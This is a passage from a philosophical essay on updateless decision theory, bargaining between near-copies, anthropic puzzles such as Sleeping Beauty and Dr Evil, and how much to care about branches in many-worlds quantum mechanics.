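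The commenter's point has some force even then. Demski argues that his alternative is better by our true values, whatever they are, but that is true only compared with an AI that updates. If our true values are nosy rainbow values, always making rainbows is worth 200 to us, and making what each world's humans want is worth only 100. We would choose the second policy only if we cared more about avoiding a total loss than about the average.

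### From what starting point could they bargain?

Demski proposes treating the rival sets of values as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would. Otherwise, it follows the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. Under nosy puppy and rainbow values, the fallback scores 90 and 100 respectively, and no policy raises one score without lowering the other. The AI may therefore do what an updating agent would, which gives the puppy lovers their puppies.

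In keep or share, the same rule favours sharing, provided A and B bargain before the toss. The fallback is then 5 each, and sharing gives each of them 2 more. After heads, the fallback is 10 for A and 0 for B, so A can only lose by sharing. Near-copies who want to bargain must therefore first agree to ignore what they have learned about who won, and the winner has no selfish reason to agree.

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Wei Dai imagines that you want only paperclips. Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. You check the digit, and it is odd. The staple maximiser now asks you to hand over the universe,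 because you would both have agreed to swap control before you knew the digit. The swap was worth ten billion times as much to you as keeping control by the weights you had then, but by your current weights you would be giving up every paperclip for a favour that could only have come in a mathematically impossible world.

The odds also affect what counts as a fair deal. If the coin in keep or share has an 80% chance of landing heads, A expects 8 from keeping and won't accept the 7 it would get if both always shared. But if B always shares and A shares only half the time, A expects 8.2 and B expects 4.2 instead of 2. Wei Dai concluded from Nesov's argument that probability acts as bargaining power. He asked what rule would turn everyone's probabilities, preferences and resources into a compromise, and whether it had to be so obvious that agents could agree on it without discussion. Nesov had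 no worked-out rule, but thought that each agent's weight should depend on how much control it has.

Caspar Oesterheld argues in a paper on cooperation across a multiverse that everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the participants' utilities. Johannes Treutlein points out that this sum is undefined until someone chooses a scale for each utility function, and that maximising it can leave a participant worse off than with no deal. Suppose we multiply all of B's utilities by ten, which doesn't change B's preferences. The sum is now largest if A shares and B keeps, because 100 for B is more than 70 for B plus 7 for A. A would then expect 3.5, less than the 5 it gets by refusing. Maximising the product of gains avoids this problem, because changing the scale multiplies every product by the same number.

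A single agent can have the same problem comparing utility scales. *Making the Best of Incomparable Utility Functions* (Nelson, 2008) describes someone who thinks the real world is equally likely to contain few people or many, and who has a separate utility function for each case but no way to compare them. This person spends half their resources on each as a "muddled compromise", though Nelson suspects they could do better.

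Near-copies also have to know whom they are bargaining with. A coin toss identifies one alternative history, but most differences between people don't come from a coin toss. In the discussion of owencb's *Counterfactual trade* (2015), a reader considers a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States who wonders how he would want to be treated if he and one of his slaves changed places. The reader finds it hard to see how any possible world could resemble ours except for that exchange. Near-copies are easier to identify because they share a history until they diverge. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* likewise thinks that an agent can coordinate more easily with close versions of itself than with distant ones.

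But near-copies with a shared past can still end up wanting exactly opposite things, and Demski's rule fails when they do. Anything that helps one of them harms the other, so the only deals both will accept leave both where they started. Their gains are then zero, which makes the product of the whole group's gains zero. The rule therefore gives such a deal the same score as no deal, even if everyone else would benefit enormously. Demski suggests that it might be enough to satisfy a "winning coalition", which would mean deciding whose values to leave out.

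## What happens to symmetry when copies observe different realities?

The two charity directors both want to feed as many people as possible, but they disagree about whether to feed 100 people in the heads world or 200 in the tails world, because each gives more weight to their own world. Suppose they started with the same mind and gave the two worlds equal weight until each saw how the coin had landed. Both now follow the rule that only the actual world matters, so each wants to feed the people in the world they observed.

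Neither director has made a mistake. If "actual" works like "here", as Lewis thought, each is right to call their own world actual and the other counterfactual, meaning a way things could have gone but didn't. They have the same values and the same rule, but following it requires them to do opposite things.

Someone who believes in only one world can reply that only one of the directors exists, so there is nobody to disagree with. That reply doesn't help people who think both worlds are real, or a single director who must choose a policy before the toss. They need something other than the word "actual" to decide how much each world counts, such as a fact that makes one world count for more, the weights the directors shared before they looked, or something in what they value.

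### Copies that cannot tell themselves apart

Copies don't have this conflict while their evidence is the same. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain in an impregnable base on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate has the same experiences and is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

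Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But the duplicate also remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, so Dr Evil can't use his memories to tell which of the two he is. Elga concludes that he should think he is equally likely to be Dr Evil or the duplicate. His plans aren't worth that risk of torture, so he should surrender.

Elga uses "predicament" to mean a possible world together with a person and a time in it. Under Elga's general principle, two predicaments deserve equal credence, or degree of belief, if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Without the restriction to one world, I would have to consider it equally likely that I am an ordinary person and that I am a brain in a vat with the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd.

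To show that the credences should be exactly equal, Elga describes a man called Al. Researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate Al in his sleep whichever way it lands. Elga argues that when Al wakes up:

1. his credence in heads should be 10%;
2. it should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al;
3. it should also stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

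Given these claims, Al must assign a credence of 5% to each of the two predicaments with heads and 45% to each of the two with tails, so he must consider it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which Al wakes up only after heads and the duplicate only after tails. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, and Elga says that he has learned nothing about the coin. But suppose Al was 80% sure of being Al when both of them woke. Learning this either-or statement should then raise his credence in heads from 10% to about 31%. His credence would stay at 10% only if he had been exactly 50% sure of being Al, so anyone who doubts Elga's conclusion has the same reason to doubt this premise.

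Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and can lead to incoherent views in paradoxical situations. Someone betting on a fair coin knows that the chance of heads is one half, but Dr Evil doesn't know the chance that he is the duplicate and merely lacks a reason to favour either answer.

Even if Elga is right, his principle can't help the charity directors. It divides credence among copies within one world, but the directors disagree about how to weigh one world against another.

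### Green rooms and red rooms

Yudkowsky's forum post *Outlawing Anthropics* adds an observation that gives the copies evidence about which world they are in. An experimenter makes twenty copies of you while you sleep. If a coin lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, the numbers are swapped. The coin stands for a digit of pi that you haven't looked up. The experimenter then asks the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if they all say yes. You care about all the copies equally.

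| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 gain $1 | 2 gain $1 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 lose $3 | 18 lose $3 |
| Total | +$12 | −$52 |

Before going to sleep, you assign heads and tails a probability of one half each, so the deal is worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, and you want your copies to refuse it.

Now you wake in a green room. A copy is nine times as likely to see green after heads as after tails, so you raise your probability of heads to 0.9. The deal is worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60, and you say yes. Every other copy in a green room reasons the same way, and together you accept a deal that loses $20 on average.

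The reversal comes from counting the same results several times. In the heads world, 18 copies jointly produce a gain of $12, and each of them counts all of it. In the tails world, only 2 copies count the loss of $52. Weighted by probability, these counts add up to 0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = $56. Dividing by 10, the average number of copies in green rooms, gives the $5.60 that each of them calculated. One reader pointed out that this calculation would be correct if every copy in a green room had a separate deal to accept. The deal would then look good before the experiment too.

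The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies should divide the responsibility, an idea Yudkowsky at first found distasteful. Each copy in a green room would take responsibility for 1/18 of the result after heads and half after tails. The deal is then worth 0.9 × $12 ÷ 18 − 0.1 × $52 ÷ 2 = −$2 to each copy, so they refuse, as they wanted to before they slept.

The same trouble arises if the deal creates one paperclip when the coin lands heads and destroys three when it lands tails. An agent that cares only about paperclips values this deal at −1 paperclip before the experiment and at +0.6 after it sees green. So the trouble is not due to the changing number of copies who benefit, which Yudkowsky had at first suspected was the cause.

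The case doesn't need copies either. In a reply headed *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, the forum member Psy-Kosh replaced them with twenty different people drawing marbles from a bucket. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green votes on the same deal. Anyone holding a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green, but they should still vote no, as they would all have agreed to do before drawing. They should not use that 90% to weigh the deal's possible outcomes, because many people produce the result together.

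Yudkowsky took the reversal as a sign that agents able to rewrite themselves would stop updating on evidence about which copy they are. This made him uneasy, because it seemed to leave him unable to deny being a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived brain that forms by chance with false memories. Wei Dai replied that an updateless AI would never conclude that it was or wasn't one, because it is always both. The closest it could come is to say that its choices matter mostly near the brains that are not Boltzmann brains, because most of the value it can create by deciding well is there.

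### Altruistic and selfish copies

In *SUDT*, Benya Fallenstein (2014) reduces the updateless method to the weighted sum from the umbrella example, applied to whole policies and using each world's prior weight. The sum doesn't depend on which situations the agent actually experiences. In the rooms case, copies decide only when they wake in a green room. Saying yes is worth −$20 and saying no $0, so altruistic copies say no.

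Fallenstein's own version of the rooms makes this harder to accept. A coin has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. After heads, a million copies wake in green rooms; after tails, one copy does and the rest wake in red rooms. The copies in green rooms must name the side that came up, and humanity dies if they are wrong. A copy that updates on waking in a green room will be about 99.9% sure of heads. But always answering "heads" saves humanity with probability 1/1,000, while always answering "tails" saves it with probability 999/1,000. Fallenstein accepts that 99.9% may be the right answer for someone who is just curious about what the world is like, but still recommends answering "tails".

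Suppose instead that each of Yudkowsky's twenty copies cares only about itself. A copy in a green room gains $1 from the deal whichever way the coin landed, so it wants to accept. A copy in a red room loses $3, so it wants the others to refuse. Like the charity directors, the copies follow the same rule but reach opposite conclusions. Before opening their eyes, they would all have agreed to refuse, because each was equally likely to see green or red, which made the deal worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $3 = −$1 to it.

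This earlier agreement doesn't bind them. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, except when its later selves have different preferences. Selfish copies do have different preferences, because each wants "everything to me". He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents able to change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. That is most plausible before the copies see their rooms. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post thought that we shouldn't expect copies to agree in the first place, because two copies playing a game against each other should both try to win.

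### What would Sleeping Beauty pay?

The best-known puzzle of this kind involves only one person. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they use a drug to make her forget Monday, then wake her once more on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. How confident should she be at that point that the coin landed heads?

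"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because on average only a third of her awakenings follow heads. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the question, because someone who always guesses heads is right in half of the experiments but at only a third of the awakenings.

Armstrong therefore asks what she should do rather than what she should believe. Each time she wakes, she can pay £*x* for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She gives each side of the coin a weight of one half throughout, and everything else depends on her values.

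If she cares about the total welfare of her waking selves, or gives all her profits to one cause, then the tails world counts twice, because she buys two coupons there. Buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, which is positive if *x* is below 2/3, so she bets like a thirder. If she cares about the average welfare of her waking selves, buying is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, so she should pay at most £1/2, as a halfer would.

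The average also depends on whom she includes. If she averages over her waking selves and ten other people who aren't offered coupons, the most she should pay rises to about 65p. As the number of other people grows, this maximum approaches £2/3.

Selfish agents can arrive at either price. In Armstrong's version for selfish agents, a coin toss determines how many people are created. Tails creates two people with identical minds, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates only one of them, each with equal probability.

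| | Chance | Beauty cares about her own body | Beauty cares about whoever has her mind, if there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

These calculations assume that the copies will decide alike. Armstrong calls this kind of assumption a linking, and a linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. Identical copies choose alike whatever they believe, so the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming, while the belief that they will choose differently would be false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts any self-confirming linking with others who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. The theory can cover agents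 who aren't identical, but they also need a fair way to divide the gains, which Armstrong doesn't supply.

Beauty's odds can also depend on whether repeating an experience makes it more valuable. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi first has her bet money on heads each time she wakes. She breaks even if she wins $2 after heads and loses $1 at each awakening after tails, which are the odds for a probability of 1/3. He then replaces the money with chocolate. At each awakening, Beauty chooses between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a new random number is below *p*. Her probability of heads is the value of *p* at which she has no preference between the two.

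Suppose eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it both times, is twice as good as eating it once. Choosing heads gives her ½ a piece on average. Choosing the generator gives her ½ × *p* + ½ × 2*p* pieces, which equals ½ when *p* = 1/3.

Now suppose that identical experiences count only once. What matters after tails is whether she gets chocolate at least once, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)². She is indifferent when

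½ = ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − (1 − *p*)²)

This simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, so *p* = (3 − √5) ÷ 2, or about 0.382. If one draw covered both awakenings, the answer would be 1/2.

The idea that identical experiences count only once has some appeal. A forum post, *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, finds it plausible that if a computer is having a happy experience, running an exact copy on a second computer adds no happiness. Matolcsi's intuition is that the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first, which puts Beauty's odds between 0.333 and 0.382. He gets back to about 1/3 by imagining that she bets on whether a happy planet appears far away. He would rather ask which bet is on offer in such puzzles than give a probability.

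### Are these odds beliefs?

The obvious objection is that a rate of exchange between copies isn't a probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a second person will exist tomorrow. A woman can give up one piece of chocolate today so that this person, if he exists, will get two. If she values his pleasure as much as her own, she is indifferent. If she is selfish, she will refuse however many pieces he would get, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is certain he will never exist.

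A reader of Matolcsi's post made a similar point, that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is "seem conceptually distinct". *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that the main rules for updating on one's own existence have their own justification as rules for belief. One can dispute that justification, but getting poor results from combining a rule with some decision theory is not a reason to reject the rule.

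This objection shows that Beauty's credence can't be read directly from her price. The marble case supports the objection, since a person can be 90% sure of the bucket and still be right to vote no. But Armstrong doesn't claim that his prices are probabilities. He argues that the usual reasons for having one exact credence, which appeal to betting and long-run frequencies, don't favour a single answer when agents have copies or lose their memories. A thirder who agrees about the prices can still insist that 1/3 is the right credence, but must defend it without relying on bets.

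### One coin, two rational credences

If beliefs about one's position have their own rules, two people who know all the same facts may have to disagree. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) describes a machine that copies two people, Freya and Wigner, into many labs, with one pair in each. A fair coin is then tossed in every lab. If it lands heads, the machine makes a second copy of Freya in that lab, but not of Wigner. Everyone then wakes up, unable to tell whether there is another Freya in their lab, and gives a credence that the lab's coin landed tails.

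With 1,000 labs, about 500 coins land heads, so 1,000 Freyas wake after heads and 500 after tails. By Elga's principle, each Freya should have a credence of 500 ÷ 1,500 = 1/3 in tails. Half of the Wigners wake after tails, so each Wigner's credence in tails should be 1/2. If *M* Freyas wake in each lab where the coin lands heads, each Freya's credence in tails should be 1 ÷ (*M* + 1), or 1% when *M* is 99.

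The difference affects what they should buy. Suppose a 66-cent ticket pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If every Freya buys one, they make about $10 in total, whereas the Wigners would lose about $160 in total by doing the same.

So far, Freya and Wigner could be answering different questions about a large crowd. Jones and Müller remove the crowd by telling each Freya the number of her lab. This is no news about the coin, so her credence should stay at 1/3. But she now knows that she is in one particular lab with one particular coin, and Wigner sees heads exactly when she does. They know the same facts, and each can work out what the other will say. Jones and Müller prove that three assumptions can't all be true here:

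- Elga's indifference principle;
- the rule that irrelevant information shouldn't change a prediction;
- the rule that if I know somebody with my theory and my information is nearly sure of something, I can be nearly sure of it too.

In an earlier version, which Müller presented in his talk *Thinking twice inside the box*, the machine doesn't copy Wigner, who stands outside the lab. He says the probability is 1/2 because the coin is fair, and he still disagrees with Freya.

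The disagreement looks less strange if each person is asking "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?" The word "I" makes this a different question for Freya and for Wigner. Jones and Müller don't think ordinary physics can answer it for Freya. Classical physics describes where every copy will be, but not which of them she should expect to become, so she has to add a principle such as Elga's. Nor can anyone test that principle from outside by repeating the experiment, because both successors would call themselves Freya. In a later talk, *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller calls cases like this "private experiments", whose outcomes people may be able to observe only for themselves. We could compare Anna's and Ben's forecasts against a long record of floods, but we couldn't check Freya's against any public record.

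Jones and Müller acknowledge that the conclusion depends on accepting Elga's principle and the thirders' way of counting. Armstrong's point about values also applies to the ticket. In a single lab, a Freya who cared about the average welfare of her copies would pay at most 50 cents for it, the same as Wigner, so their bets would match even if their credences differed.

### What could break the tie?

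The charity directors, unlike Freya and Wigner, are in different worlds. If they go back to the equal weights they had before the toss, feeding people in the heads world scores 0.5 × 100 = 50 and feeding people in the tails world scores 0.5 × 200 = 100, so both will choose to feed people in the tails world. Altruistic copies can always reach agreement this way if they began with the same prior. The director who saw heads then lets 100 people go hungry in what that director calls the actual world, for the same kind of reason that someone pays Omega after tails.

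A reader of Fallenstein's post showed that we can describe this director's behaviour as a preference, whereas a defender of updating will say that setting the other world's weight to zero merely records the discovery of which world is actual. The reader imagined an agent that keeps its prior but assigns the same utility to everything that happens in worlds it doesn't inhabit. Nothing it does can make those worlds better or worse by its own values, so it acts as though their weight were zero. In the counterfactual mugging, it makes the same choice as an agent that updates.

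Fallenstein agreed that the reader's agent should follow its own values, because a decision theory isn't meant to determine what anyone should want. Fallenstein also admitted that the case for updateless choices has to address this redescription of updating, and gave two reasons to resist it. One was personal: Fallenstein would still care about the real world after turning out to be a version that nobody ever experiences being, but whose choices affect that world.

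The other reason is that the redescription doesn't always match updating. Suppose an agent's policy determines whether it will exist. To compare existing with not existing, the reader's agent needs a utility for the worlds it isn't in. If its life would be worth 10, it will choose to exist when that utility is 0 but not when it is 20. Updating on an observation never provides that utility, so the agent would have to get it from somewhere else.

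## Does many-worlds physics say how much to care about each branch?

The weights in the last few cases came from a fair coin or from a prior that the agent simply had. Quantum mechanics looks more promising for anyone who hopes that weights are facts. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of an experiment occurs in its own branch, and the mathematics assigns each branch a number. If any physical quantity determines how much a world should count, it is probably this one.

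### A number for every branch

Some atoms have a property called spin. Whenever physicists measure it along a chosen direction, they find it either up or down. Before the measurement, the atom can be in a superposition, a state that combines both. Each part of the superposition has an amplitude (a complex number), and the squares of the amplitudes' sizes add up to 1. If the square is 0.9 for down and 0.1 for up, physicists who measure many atoms in this state will find about 90% of them down. The rule that these squares give the probabilities is called the Born rule.

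In the textbook account, measuring the atom makes the superposition collapse at random into one of its parts. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse. The remaining equation contains no randomness and applies to the experimenter as well as the atom, so she ends up in a superposition too. She sees "down" in one part and "up" in the other. Contact with the surroundings soon stops the two parts from noticeably affecting each other, a process called decoherence. *Everett Encyclopedia Chapter* describes the resulting parts as effectively isolated branches or worlds.

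If both results are certain to occur, it is unclear what the 0.9 is a probability of. It is also unclear why the numbers should be 0.9 and 0.1 rather than one half each if each result occurs in one branch.

### Caring without uncertainty

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers the first problem by giving up the claim that the observer is uncertain about what she will see. Suppose Alice accepts Everett's theory and is about to measure the atom. She knows that two future people will remember being Alice, and that one will see "down" and the other "up". The philosopher Simon Saunders had argued that she should still expect to become exactly one of them and wonder which. Greaves replies that people can be uncertain only about a fact they don't know, and that there is no further fact about which of the two is really Alice.

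But Alice can still care about what happens. Greaves relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is having future successors with the right mental and causal connections to oneself. Alice has two such successors, so her ordinary reasons for looking after her future self apply to both, and she has to decide how to balance their interests. In Greaves's example, if Alice signs a form, her spin-down successor will get chocolate and her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which Alice hates. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything.

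Let the chocolate be worth 1, the olives −1, and getting nothing 0. If Alice weights her successors by squared amplitude, signing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so she should sign. If she weights them equally, signing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and she has no reason to prefer either option.

Greaves proposes that a rational person in this situation cares about her successors in proportion to their squared amplitudes. The 0.9 is then a degree of care, and the numbers together form a caring measure. This resembles Wei Dai's fourth reading, but Greaves thinks rationality requires these particular weights, while Wei Dai thought an agent might be allowed to have arbitrary ones.

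Ordinary uncertainty returns after the branches separate but before Alice's successors look at the device, when neither of them knows which branch they are in. In *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, Carroll bases an account of the Born rule, developed with Charles Sebens, on this uncertainty. The physicist Lev Vaidman similarly connected branches with ignorance in a thought experiment about a sleeping pill. Greaves agrees that the successors are uncertain, and that Alice could adopt in advance whatever policy they would rationally want. But she thinks this hides the real reason for signing, which is that Alice cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate.

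Someone might object to many-worlds, as Adams did to modal realism, that choosing is pointless if everything happens anyway. Greaves answers that Alice chooses between two whole sets of branches, and only the set she chooses will exist. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, is less sure, because Alice's intention always has a small amplitude of failing, so some of her successors do the opposite of what she decided. She can dismiss those successors only if she already has a reason to give small amplitudes little weight.

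### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent who believes Everett's theory has to use squared amplitudes. The philosopher David Wallace developed the argument in several papers, including *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). In Greaves's version, it makes three kinds of assumption:

- **Decision theory.** Alice's preferences obey the usual axioms. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and she never ranks an option lower if it is at least as good in every branch.
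- **Physicality.** If two descriptions refer to the same physical situation, Alice values them equally.
- **Measurement Neutrality.** Alice doesn't care how a device carries out a measurement, provided that the atom's state, the quantity measured and the rewards for each result are the same.

The argument begins with branches of equal amplitude. Wallace (2005) gives a simple version in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. A particle decays in one branch and not in the other, and the agent can bet $1,000 on decay or on no decay. Within a millisecond of the result, a physical process pays the winner and erases every trace of what the particle did and which bet the agent made. Either bet then leaves exactly the same universe, with one successor who has the money and one who doesn't. An agent who cares only about having the money afterwards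 should therefore be indifferent between the bets, which means giving each branch a weight of one half. Since the agent doesn't care about the erasure, the weights should be the same without it.

Alice's atom has unequal amplitudes, so the argument needs more steps:

1. Let the device measure the atom indirectly, by linking it to a second system with ten possible results. Nine of these results go with down and one with up, and each has a squared amplitude of 0.1.
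2. The ten branches have equal amplitudes, so Alice should give each of them a weight of one tenth.
3. Nine of them are spin-down branches, so down has a total weight of 0.9.
4. By Measurement Neutrality, down must have the same weight when the device measures the atom directly and produces only two branches.

Greaves accepts the decision theory and thinks Physicality is obviously true, but considers Measurement Neutrality the weak point. If Alice were going to see just one result and didn't know which, it would be odd for her to care how the device worked. But on Greaves's reading, the direct measurement gives Alice two successors and the indirect one gives her ten, and it is not obviously irrational for her to care how many she has.

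### Could Alice just count branches?

An egalitarian who cares equally about every successor accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. They give the outcome "down" a weight of 0.9 when there are ten branches and 0.5 when there are two. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) explains why branch counting generally conflicts with experiment. If a measurement produces J branches, counting gives each a probability of 1/J, which usually differs from the branch's squared amplitude.

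Greaves replies that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Decoherence separates branches only approximately, and slightly different ways of dividing the quantum state can give very different numbers. How fine a difference should count as a new branch is also arbitrary, and many of the processes that cause branching involve continuous quantities such as position. But the total squared amplitude of the spin-down branches stays close to 0.9 however we divide them. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight on Robust Record Sectors* (2026) proves a related result, that under certain conditions squared amplitude is the only weight that remains stable when we divide records of results more finely. The paper says that this is not a theorem about how agents should divide their credence, and it assumes nothing about rational choice. So it can help explain why squared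 amplitude is special, but it doesn't give Alice a reason to care about it.

Wallace adds that nobody could live by counting branches, because they would have to track every microscopic event that causes a split. He compares this to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. A person with that wish would have to choose partners on other grounds, and it would hardly make sense to say that they wanted a partner with a prime number of atoms.

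The physicist Jacques Mallah isn't persuaded. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), he points out that which strategies people can carry out has no bearing on whether branching affects probabilities. And if the correct weights depended on the number of branches, but there were no such number, then no weights would be correct, including squared amplitudes.

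The reply to the egalitarian may also be circular. We can treat branches as separate worlds only if we ignore the small amplitudes with which they still interfere, and Greaves notes that interference may be common among branches of extremely low amplitude. If so, we need a reason to neglect those branches before we can use decoherence. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the formal proof mostly correct but similarly argues that Wallace's way of identifying branches doesn't work as expected without the Born rule.

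Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, describes a Stoic who thinks that, whatever bet he makes, a freak quantum event will give him all the money in the universe in some branch. He expects to get that money, so he is indifferent between all bets. Finkelstein argues that the Stoic satisfies every axiom of Wallace's 2009 proof of the Born rule. The Stoic seems absurd because we think he should ignore a branch with a squared amplitude of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but an argument for the Born rule can't assume that.

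Greaves thinks we should accept caring about each branch in proportion to its squared amplitude as a nearly basic principle, partly because there are no sensible alternatives. On this view, the Deutsch-Wallace proof shows that the principle is coherent but won't persuade anyone who rejects it. She compares this to ordinary self-interest. If being the same person over time is just a matter of mental and causal connections, we can't prove to someone that they ought to care about a future person connected to them in those ways, though most of us think they should.

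### Are there really no alternatives?

In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price answered Greaves by suggesting a systematic alternative. A character called Heretic applies the Born rule to the wrong quantum state, which she gets by transforming the actual state by a fixed rule. When an atom's squared amplitudes are one half each for up and down, she weights the branches 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down. She prefers to bet on down even if someone will erase the result, because she thinks she is twice as likely to win that way.

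This is a good objection to an argument about likelihood, but Heretic's position is harder to defend if the weights represent care. After the erasure, both bets leave one successor with the money and one without, and the amplitudes are the same. Heretic must therefore care more about a successor because of a spin result that left no trace. She can have that preference, but nothing about the successor seems to justify it.

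Mallah describes another rule, a toy example from the philosopher David Albert, which weights each branch by its squared amplitude multiplied by the mass, or "fatness", of the observer in it. Suppose Alice's spin-down successor will weigh 50 kilograms and her spin-up successor 100. The products are 0.9 × 50 = 45 and 0.1 × 100 = 10, so Alice would give the spin-down successor about 82% of her care and the other about 18%. *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007) records a discussion of Albert's talk on probability in which the philosopher David Papineau singles out the fatness argument for comment.

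Nobody recommends the fatness rule, but it uses physical quantities and doesn't require anyone to count branches. It also raises the question of why a "thicker" branch, one with a larger squared amplitude, should matter more. Greaves suggests that we can think of there being more of the spin-down successor, although both are fully real. But there is also more of a successor who weighs twice as much, and we don't usually think this person's interests count double.

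Papineau, whose defence both Greaves and Price discuss, argues that ordinary probability is no better off. If I choose the act that is most likely to get me what I want, I may still fail, and philosophers have no agreed explanation of why I should care about likelihood. He concludes that Everettians may simply assume that squared amplitude should guide choice. Price answers that a probability is a guide to acting under uncertainty, as a map is a guide to getting around. If a map marks where to find water, we don't need a further principle telling thirsty people to go there. But squared amplitude already plays a role in physics that has nothing to do with anyone's choices, so we need an argument before we can use it as a guide.

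### Price's agent who looks at all the branches

Price's main objection is that Everett's theory gives people something new to care about. In a single world, only one of the outcomes Alice considers will happen, but in Everett's theory she produces a group of outcomes and can have preferences about the group, such as wanting nobody in it to suffer. Maximising a weighted sum is only one way to rank groups, and Alice isn't irrational if she prefers another.

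To show that other rankings can be attractive, Price imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of his other leg, and he is willing to accept a small risk of dying in the operation. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without it in another ward. This bothers him much more than the risk did, and learning that the other ward is in a branch with a very low weight doesn't help.

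In a single world, Price says, we can discount an unlikely victim because we are confident that there won't be one. If the operation succeeds, there was never a version of him who died. In Everett's theory, the victim in the low-weight branch exists and suffers. Alice could therefore refuse to sign the form, even though the weighted sum is 0.8, because she won't make one successor miserable so that another can have chocolate.

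Greaves replied in a 2007 panel discussion that this differs from sharing goods among several people, because all of Alice's successors are Alice. People do put up with pain for their own later benefit when they wouldn't impose it on somebody else. Price thinks it makes no difference whether the people affected are "me", since decision theory starts from whatever the agent cares about when choosing. Greaves's reply is also weak because someone who goes to the dentist later enjoys healthy teeth, but the successor who eats the olives never gets the chocolate. In that respect, Alice's successors are more like different people than one person at different times.

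Finkelstein describes a different egalitarian from Greaves's, one who accepts the squared amplitudes as branch weights but wants his successors to be as equal as possible. He would rather they got $2 and $3 in equally weighted branches than $1 and $4, although both options average $2.50. Wallace's axiom of Diachronic Consistency forbids some of this agent's choices. It says roughly that an agent mustn't prefer a plan that none of their successors would prefer when the time came. The egalitarian can break this rule because he compares all his descendants, while each successor thinks only about their own. Finkelstein answers that people often have concerns that their descendants won't share. He asks "do you even know the quantum weight of the branch you inhabit?" and argues that caring about branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes is also such a concern, because the successors have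 no interest in the weights of the branches they came from.

### More existence or more people?

If squared amplitude measured something we already value, Alice would have a reason to care about it. Vaidman, in *Time Symmetry and the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, calls it a "measure of existence". He says it isn't a real probability and its main purpose is to help a gambler choose the bets that get the most for all their successors. This advice rests on the principle that we should care about our successors in proportion to their measures of existence. Price doesn't see why concern for people should depend on how much they exist rather than on whether they are real; the olives taste just as bad to a successor with a measure of 0.1.

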